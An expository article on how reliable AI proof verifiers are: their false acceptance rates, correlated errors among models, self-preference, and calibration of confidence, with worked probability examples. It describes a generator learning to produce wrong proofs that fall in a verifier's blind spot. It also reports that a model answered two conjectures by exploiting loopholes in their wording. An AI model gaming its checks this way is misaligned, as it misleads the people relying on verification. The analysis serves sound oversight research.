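$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Here $R_{\text{format}}$ checks that the output has the required format, and $R_Y$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s$. The generator's grade for its own proof is $s'$, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. If the format is right and the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are as follows:

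| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it labels its failed proof as failed, and nothing if it labels the same proof as correct. Giving up is still a poor strategy, because a correct proof receives at least 0.76.

The formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, so if the verifier wrongly accepts a proof, the generator earns the full reward for calling it correct. The formula also doesn't train the generator to report a probability. Suppose the generator estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of getting a 1 and a 40% chance of getting a 0. Its expected $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0.6 if it answers 1, 0.5 if it answers 0.5, and 0.4 if it answers 0, so its best answer is 1. Under the Brier score, its best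 answer would be 0.6.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new graded examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier vote on each reported fault. If enough confirmed reports supported the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no run found a genuine fault, it received a 1, the grade for a correct proof. This process replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its grades agreed well with experts' judgments, but if every run misses a fault, the flawed proof becomes a training example of a correct one.

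For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote and checked proofs in a large search. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs based on the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until some proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

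Every problem that the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the checks accept correct proofs. The evidence that they reject wrong ones is weaker, because the model failed to fully solve only four of the 24 problems. The evidence for some other reported gains, such as the improvement from repeated revision on Olympiad shortlist problems, is weaker still because it relies on grades from DeepSeek's own verifier.

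### How often verifiers accept wrong proofs

A single accuracy figure can hide how often a verifier accepts wrong proofs. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three verifiers and tested them on 238 human-graded proofs of contest problems, 141 right and 97 wrong. The largest verifier judged 82.4% of the proofs correctly. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest general models tested, each judged about 75% correctly.

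Yang and colleagues report that their smallest verifier judged 76.8% of proofs correctly. It caught 62% of the wrong proofs that relied on unjustified assumptions, 57% of those with incomplete logic and 56% of those with made-up conclusions. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 43% of the wrong proofs and rejected about 10% of the right ones. Its accuracy fell to 67.5% on a version of the test written like research articles and to 58.2% on one written like posts on a math forum.

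Naik and colleagues tested six newer models on proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models scored lower mainly because they accepted more wrong proofs, at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average than the large models. The two groups' rates of rejecting right proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

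The prompt also mattered a great deal. One that demanded strict step-by-step grading brought false acceptance close to zero in most models, but only by making them reject more proofs overall, including many correct ones. It cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. A verifier's error rates therefore apply only to the model and prompt that were tested. Naik and colleagues got better results by calling a model twelve times, using eight different prompts, and accepting a proof if at least eight of the calls approved it. With this method, the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of incorrect proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones on one of the three datasets.

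University-level proofs are harder to judge. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts graded 888 AI-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. The table shows how often some of the eleven models tested made each kind of mistake.

| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
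| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

When GPT-5.5 accepts a proof like these, the odds that the proof is right roughly triple. Acceptance by Claude Opus 4.8 multiplies those odds by only about 1.6. A rejection from Claude Opus 4.8 is much more informative, because the model rejects wrong proofs about ten times as often as right ones.

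These rates are higher than a mathematician would see on an ordinary batch of proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed. The rates depend heavily on which proofs are tested. On one of Naik and colleagues' Olympiad datasets, GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% of wrong proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a low effort setting, accepted 14%. On the university-level proofs, the figures were 35% and 51%. The two tests used different prompts and settings, so the difference in proofs may not explain the whole gap, but a false acceptance rate from contest problems is a poor guide to the rate on research papers.

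A model can also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' analysis. This matters when the generator revises its proof in response to the explanation. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error.

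Kong and colleagues also compared writing and checking directly, using 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. Models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This is compatible with Jain's finding, since a model can get better at checking while its problem solving improves even faster. But models that wrote better proofs weren't reliably better at checking overall, partly because GPT-5.5 rejected so many correct proofs.

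One way to reduce false acceptance is to run several checks and accept a proof only if it passes all of them. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examines this method. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and tried the method with eight checks on 94 proofs not used in training. The share of wrong proofs accepted fell from 23% to 15%, while the share of right proofs rejected rose from about 19% to 21%. The checks evidently tend to miss the same errors, because if their mistakes were independent, fewer than one wrong proof in 100,000 would have passed all eight.

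The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. None of the tests includes OpenAI's later model Astra, which produced results on ten open problems in August 2026, so the test figures may understate what the best verifiers can now do. OpenAI released formal certificates in Lean for all ten results, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), so the results are little evidence of how well Astra judges a written proof.

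### The record on research problems

Aletheia, which is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, writes, checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) describes a trial of the system on 700 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed as open in Thomas Bloom's database. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the system's own checks and literature searches narrowed down the candidates, and human experts then judged whether the remaining answers were correct and new.

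The trial classified 13 problems as addressed. Aletheia found apparently new solutions to five and located existing solutions to the other eight in the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, 2026) counts four autonomous solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix new proofs with literature searches and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. We can't calculate Aletheia's false acceptance rate from the 13 either, because experts had already removed the failures, which a mathematician without such a panel would also have received.

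First Proof is a project by mathematicians who wanted a fairer test. In early 2026 they published ten problems from their own research whose proofs had never appeared in print or online. Anyone could work on the problems for a week before the organizers released the solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that experts judged about five of the answers from an internal OpenAI model to be correct. A majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's answers. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave Aletheia two runs at each problem and counted the better one. Experts don't always agree on whether a research proof works, as the need for a majority vote shows, so the outcomes used to score a verifier are somewhat uncertain.

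Aletheia gave two answers to the seventh problem, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to find the error with a checking agent that used GPT-5.4. The flawed proof assumed that certain groups were linear, which isn't true in general but is a convention that specialists accept in the context of the problem. An agent without guidance could easily object to this assumption and so reject the proof for the wrong reason. To test whether the agent could find the real error, the researchers had to state the assumption explicitly and cut out the second half of the answer.

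The organizers of First Proof didn't grade answers to the first ten problems or set rules for how people could use AI on them. For the second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, they tested and graded four systems themselves, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

OpenAI's October 2026 release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of results. An internal model produced the manuscripts after attempting about 4,000 problems. None listed a human author, and about half were unverified at release. OpenAI said it had formalized 300 of the main results by then and was publishing the collection to help mathematics advance.

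24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers because of an elementary error and corrected several others whose flaws invalidated the claimed results. The withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the 722, but that figure reflects only errors found in a few days, and referees can take years over a difficult paper. The number of attempts is also a reason to expect more errors. If the model had truly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and its checks had accepted 5% of the failed attempts, about 185 wrong results would have passed. Where formal proofs exist, they should have caught many of these, provided that each proof matches the claim in its manuscript.

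Critics also complained that the papers were almost impossible to read. According to 24tv.ua's summary of her article in The Conversation, Melissa Lee says that a senior colleague looked up a problem he had long found interesting and couldn't make sense of the proof. He would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and the response described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is weak evidence that the result is wrong, since models also reject valid proofs and any claimed proof of a famous conjecture invites skepticism. Her experiment illustrates how little a reader can learn by using one AI system to check another when neither has a known error rate on such problems.

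Outside readers initially could not check OpenAI's proof about Yang-Mills theory. The company announced the result on October 26 with two others, one on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and one on a hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. It released the model's output for those two but withheld the Yang-Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said that before any release it "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

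Such a delay could prevent a repeat of the October withdrawals. But mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London three days later argued that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress, Hindustan Times reports. Until mathematicians outside the company can read the proof and look for mistakes, it adds nothing to the public record of how often OpenAI's written proofs are correct.

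## Why several checks can share one mistake

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong proofs. If they make their mistakes independently, both will accept only 4% of wrong proofs (20% × 20%). Without independence, multiplying the error rates does not give the correct figure.

Suppose each check accepts a share p of wrong proofs. For each wrong proof, record a 1 for a check that accepts it and a 0 for a check that rejects it. Each check's record has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the correlation between the two records is:

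$$r = \frac{P(\text{both accept}\mid\text{wrong}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Rearranging this gives the joint false acceptance rate:

$$P(\text{both accept}\mid\text{wrong}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

When each of two checks accepts 20% of wrong proofs (p = 20%), 4% of wrong proofs pass both if the checks' errors are independent (r = 0). If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, 12% pass both, so the second check accepts 60% of the wrong proofs that got past the first. If r = 1, 20% pass both and the second check adds nothing.

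Suppose 10% of a model's candidate proofs are correct, and 90% of those pass both checks. If the checks err independently, 4% of the incorrect proofs also pass both, and the probability that an accepted proof is correct is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.9 × 0.04), or 71%. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, 12% of the incorrect proofs pass both, and the probability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.9 × 0.12), or 45%, so an accepted proof is still more likely to be wrong than right.

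The formula also covers a safety case with two arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing. Both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but 5.5% of the time if r = 0.5.

### Repeating the same check

With three or more checks, the result depends on why the errors are correlated. Suppose a verifier has a blind spot, and one in nine wrong proofs contains a mistake it never notices. It accepts each of the other wrong proofs 10% of the time, independently on each run. Its overall false acceptance rate is still 20%, and the correlation between two runs is 0.5. The table compares this verifier with independent checks, assuming 90% of correct proofs pass regardless of the number of checks.

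| Checks | Wrong proofs that pass, independent checks | Accepted proofs that are correct | Wrong proofs that pass, shared blind spot | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 4% | 71% | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 93% | 11.2% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 99.7% | 11.1% | 47% |

Two runs catch nearly everything that this verifier can catch, and no number of further runs will raise the mathematician's confidence above about 47%.

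### Programmers who worked separately

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

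Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

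Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. Given these failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. This mistake made one program fail on 37 inputs and another fail on 231, including the same 37. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all affected programs from both universities, so distance and separate teaching hadn't prevented them.

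The experiment used students, a single task and programs of about 1,000 lines or fewer. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. The original paper claims only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

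Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who work separately can fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programmers chosen at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

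Here p is the average of θ. The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty raises the probability of joint failure above p². This is the formula from the start of the section, with r·p(1 − p) equal to the variance of θ. For proofs, θ(x) is the share of verifiers that would accept a particular wrong proof x.

Eckhardt and Lee gave an invented example in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation in difficulty between inputs that they thought reasonable, reaching that rate would take 17 programs. Adding programs can even do harm, because on an input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong.

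### Correlated errors between language models

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

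Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models agree by chance. If the trend continues, the most capable model available as a checker will also tend to be one of the least independent.

More recent models show a similar pattern when they act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two proof verifiers had this correlation and each accepted 20% of wrong proofs, 13% of wrong proofs would pass both. The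 correlation could be quite different for proofs, since checking a proof is a different task from comparing two responses.

One way to describe a panel of n judges is by its effective number of independent votes, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar r}$$

However many judges join, the panel can't be worth more than $1/\bar r$ independent votes, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of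 automatic labeling for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. These vote counts measure how much information a panel's votes contain, but don't directly give the chance that its verdict is right.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of this correlation. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much human annotators disagreed about each question, and this estimate accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some questions may be hard for most models but easy for people, which would be a reason to include a person among the checks.

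### Checking one's own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that the bias is clearest when a model scores or compares free-form text, and stronger in models that are better at recognizing their own writing. The paper's own test used four models and a task with checkable instructions, and found little or no self-preference. Judging a written proof partly resembles both situations, because the proof is either right or wrong but the judge has to read prose to decide.

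Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model.

A model can also favor its own errors without recognizing its own writing. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models by giving them wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had produced each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

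Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing the original wrong answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. A fresh instance that repeats a mistake will tend to accept it when checking, so hiding the earlier reasoning solves only part of the problem.

### How selection finds a verifier's blind spots

Shared mistakes matter more when a model produces many proofs and few are right. Suppose it makes 9,010 attempts at hard problems, and 10 are correct. Because of its blind spot, the verifier accepts 1,000 of the wrong proofs on every run. It has a 10% chance of accepting each of the other 8,000 on each run. On average, 1,800 wrong proofs pass the first check, 1,080 also pass a second, and 1,008 also pass a third.

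Before any checks, 11% of the wrong proofs are in the blind spot. Among the wrong proofs that remain, that share rises to 56% after one check, 93% after two and 99% after three. The three checks remove about 89% of the wrong proofs, but even if all ten correct proofs pass, fewer than 1% of the accepted proofs are correct.

Training a generator to satisfy the verifier can make this worse, because the generator learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose that at first 1% of its proofs are correct, 11% are wrong in ways the verifier never notices, and 88% are wrong in ways it usually notices. The verifier accepts these three groups 90%, 100% and 10% of the time. In a deliberately crude model of training, each round changes how common each group is in proportion to its acceptance rate:

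| Rounds of training | Correct proofs | Wrong, in the blind spot | Wrong, outside it | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 88% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 53% | 43% | 60% |
| 2 | 6% | 87% | 7% | 93% |
| 3 | 6% | 93% | 1% | 99% |

The verifier doesn't change, but its false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 99%. The share of all proofs it accepts also rises, from 21% to 99%, which a developer could mistake for a huge improvement in the generator. Real training should do better, because it can teach the generator more mathematics and because developers can update the verifier as the generator changes, as DeepSeek did. But the false acceptance rate after training may still be far higher than the rate measured before it.

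For this reason, the protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows a model to act as the checker only if there is a limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the system defending the claim uses. Good average performance on past claims doesn't establish such a limit.

A similar effect can appear without training. Jin and colleagues ran their models through five rounds of checking and revising. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the verifier, while only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct.

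### Making a second check more independent

The easiest way to vary the checks is to give the same model different instructions. Naik and colleagues found that small models could detect most reasoning errors when a set of prompts told them to look for errors in different ways. But some of these prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so requiring a proof to pass all of them would often reject correct proofs. Their voting method avoids this by not requiring every call to approve the proof.

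Using another company's model can help too, although it's hard to tell whether the benefit comes from the model being different or being better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so GPT-5.4's skill may explain much of the gain. A cheaper outside model did no better on its own than the original model.

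Weaker models may also make more independent errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority verdict rose only from 90% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves.

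The same model can do better if it checks something more specific than whether the answer is right. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then had a fresh instance look for that detail without seeing either answer. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that had the model judge without seeing the proposed answer. A mathematician could similarly work out what a proof implies in a small case, then ask another instance to calculate that case without seeing the proof.

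A program can do calculations more reliably than a language model, and convincing prose has no effect on it. If a proof claims that two formulas are always equal, a program can evaluate both at thousands of points and may find one where they differ. This works only for claims that someone can turn into a calculation. A proof assistant's mistakes should have little in common with those of a model reading prose. But two proof checkers can have faults at the same time, and the formal proof may differ from the written one, as happened with Navier-Stokes.

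People can add a different perspective, but there is limited evidence about how independent they are of each other. In Kohli's study, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favors people because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority vote of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. People do share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

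Any second reviewer, human or AI, should also work without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which models that could see previous reviewers' conclusions simply agreed with them.

The mathematician can measure how much two verifiers' errors overlap by giving both the same proofs with known errors. When each verifier accepts 40 of 200 wrong proofs, she should expect about 8 to pass both if their errors are independent, and 24 if their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5. The proofs should come from the current version of the generator, since training may have taught it to make mistakes that neither verifier notices.

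## Measuring and calibrating a model's stated confidence

A verifier that only accepts or rejects proofs doesn't show a mathematician which of twenty accepted proofs are most likely to be wrong. If each proof came with a reliable probability of being correct, she could read the doubtful ones first and decide which theorems to build on. There are four common ways to get such a probability from a language model, and each measures something different.

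### Four sources of a confidence score

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage after it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead told models to pick one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), without any reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models claimed 88% confidence on average. As people often do, the models favored round numbers and adjusted too little to difficulty. Ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%. On one level of a test with four difficulty levels, the models claimed 80.5% confidence on average but were right 92% of the time.

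Rounding a model's stated confidence matters for long proofs, which may need every step to be about 99.99% reliable. A model that chooses between 95% and 100% can't distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of error from a 1 in 10,000 chance in its stated confidence.

The second method uses the probabilities behind the text. A language model generates one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the scores for "True" and "False":

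$$c = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{False}}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ are the two scores, and $c$ is the model's confidence that its answer is right. This method avoids round numbers, but outsiders often can't use it. Developers of leading reasoning models generally keep the scores private, as Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*.

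Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this method on five small models with multiple-choice questions. The baseline was the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, adjusted for the option's length. On a set of hard science questions, asking for "True" or "False" raised the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.555 to 0.886. On questions about common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and a small DeepSeek model fell from 0.614 to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. Rewording the prompt changed a smaller Qwen model's score from 0.548 to 0.620.

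Phalod cut off all text at 256 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about a forty-page proof. A model that answers with a single "True" or "False" token has no room to go through the argument. If the model writes out a check first, the token will mostly repeat that check's verdict, and its probability may be close to 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong.

Agreement among samples is the third source. If a model attempts a contest problem 20 times and gets 204 in 17 of them, its confidence in 204 is 85%. This measures how consistently the model reaches an answer, which is a poor guide to correctness if the model tends to repeat a particular mistake. The method doesn't work when the task is to prove a given statement. The problem supplies the conclusion, so agreement is 100% even if all the proofs are wrong. Comparing the arguments doesn't solve this, since two correct proofs may have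 no steps in common. The mathematician could ask the model many times whether the conjecture is true and count the answers, but that would measure confidence in the conjecture, not in a proof of it.

The last source is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for many answers they know to be right or wrong, then train the probe to predict which are right. The probe picks up whatever in the activations went along with correctness in its training examples, which might be the topic of a problem rather than the quality of the argument. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use a two-layer network as their probe and note that probes often work best on the kind of material they were trained on. A probe for forty-page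 proofs would need many such proofs with known errors, and few exist.

### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested a model's stated confidence on open research problems. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were meant to be lesser known and half moderately well known. The model could include only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, which ruled out famous problems. It then gave each a chance of success between 50% and 99%.

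Until September 1, the same model family worked on all 100 problems, using literature searches, computer calculations and several instances in parallel. A separate instance had to approve every claimed solution, and the successful ones were then formalized in Lean.

Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of these while preparing the list, and other people had published solutions to the other six. Three more problems had no clear true-or-false statement. The model answered the last two by exploiting gaps in the team's wording. In one, the wording allowed a parameter to be zero, in which case every function satisfies the key equation.

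The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%. People solved three more after the forecast date, but these count as failures because the forecasts were about whether the model would solve them.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
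| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The average forecast was 0.617, so a calibrated model would have solved about 54 problems. If the outcomes were independent, its chance of solving nine or fewer would have been about 1 in $10^{24}$. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time.

The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts still seem to contain some information about which problems the model could solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or higher (23.5%), but only 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). Forecasting a 9/87 chance for every problem would have given a Brier score of about 0.093 (9/87 × 78/87) and an ECE of zero. But the AUROC would have been 0.5, so those forecasts would not have helped in choosing which problem to try, and nobody knew the 9/87 figure in advance.

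The evidence about ranking is much weaker than the evidence of overconfidence. One argument solved two of the nine problems and another solved three, so the nine successes come from six groups of related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value for guessing. They don't say how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have made its ranking look better.

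The exclusions hardly affect the main result. With all 100 problems included, 13 of them successes, the Brier score is 0.346 and the AUROC is 0.709. A more serious limit is that the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the study can't show whether the model recognizes a hopeless problem. The study also covers only one model and one field.

The forecasts were high partly because the model repeatedly treated a promising reduction as a proof. For example, the problem that received the 90% forecast was about a kind of minimal surface, and the model reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

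All of these forecasts came before the model attempted the problems, so they estimate its chance of finding a solution, not the chance that a finished proof is correct. A model could reasonably give itself a 10% chance of proving a conjecture, then find a short proof, check it and be 95% confident in it. The study provides no evidence about whether that 95% would be reliable.

### Confidence in a finished proof

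In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the statements of 398 theorems, without the proofs, and asked for a proof of each along with the model's confidence. The theorems came from 138 papers accepted at two 2026 conferences on theoretical computer science. Three instances of GPT-5.5 judged each proof, which counted as a success if at least two approved it.

The benchmark's measure of miscalibration is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap in each band before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The effort setting in the table controls how much reasoning a model does.

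| Model and effort setting | Calibration error | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 17.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 19.1% | 10.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest errors, but Yang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show it can pick out its few successful proofs. A model that put 0% on every proof would also have an error of about 2%, or slightly more depending on the bands. GPT-5.6 Sol's error of 4.3% is more impressive, because always answering 0% would have given an error of at least 15.6%. But a model could still get a low error by always answering about 15%. The benchmark reports no AUROC for these forecasts, so we don't know how well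 any of the models ranked their own proofs.

The labels are another problem because they record whether GPT-5.5 approved a proof, not whether the proof was correct. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. This is encouraging, but the result would not be surprising even if a fifth of accepted proofs were wrong. Because most submitted proofs fail, even a low rate of false acceptances could make a large share of the accepted proofs wrong. If the judges accepted every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones, about 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 72 accepted proofs at the max setting would be wrong.

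### Does longer reasoning help?

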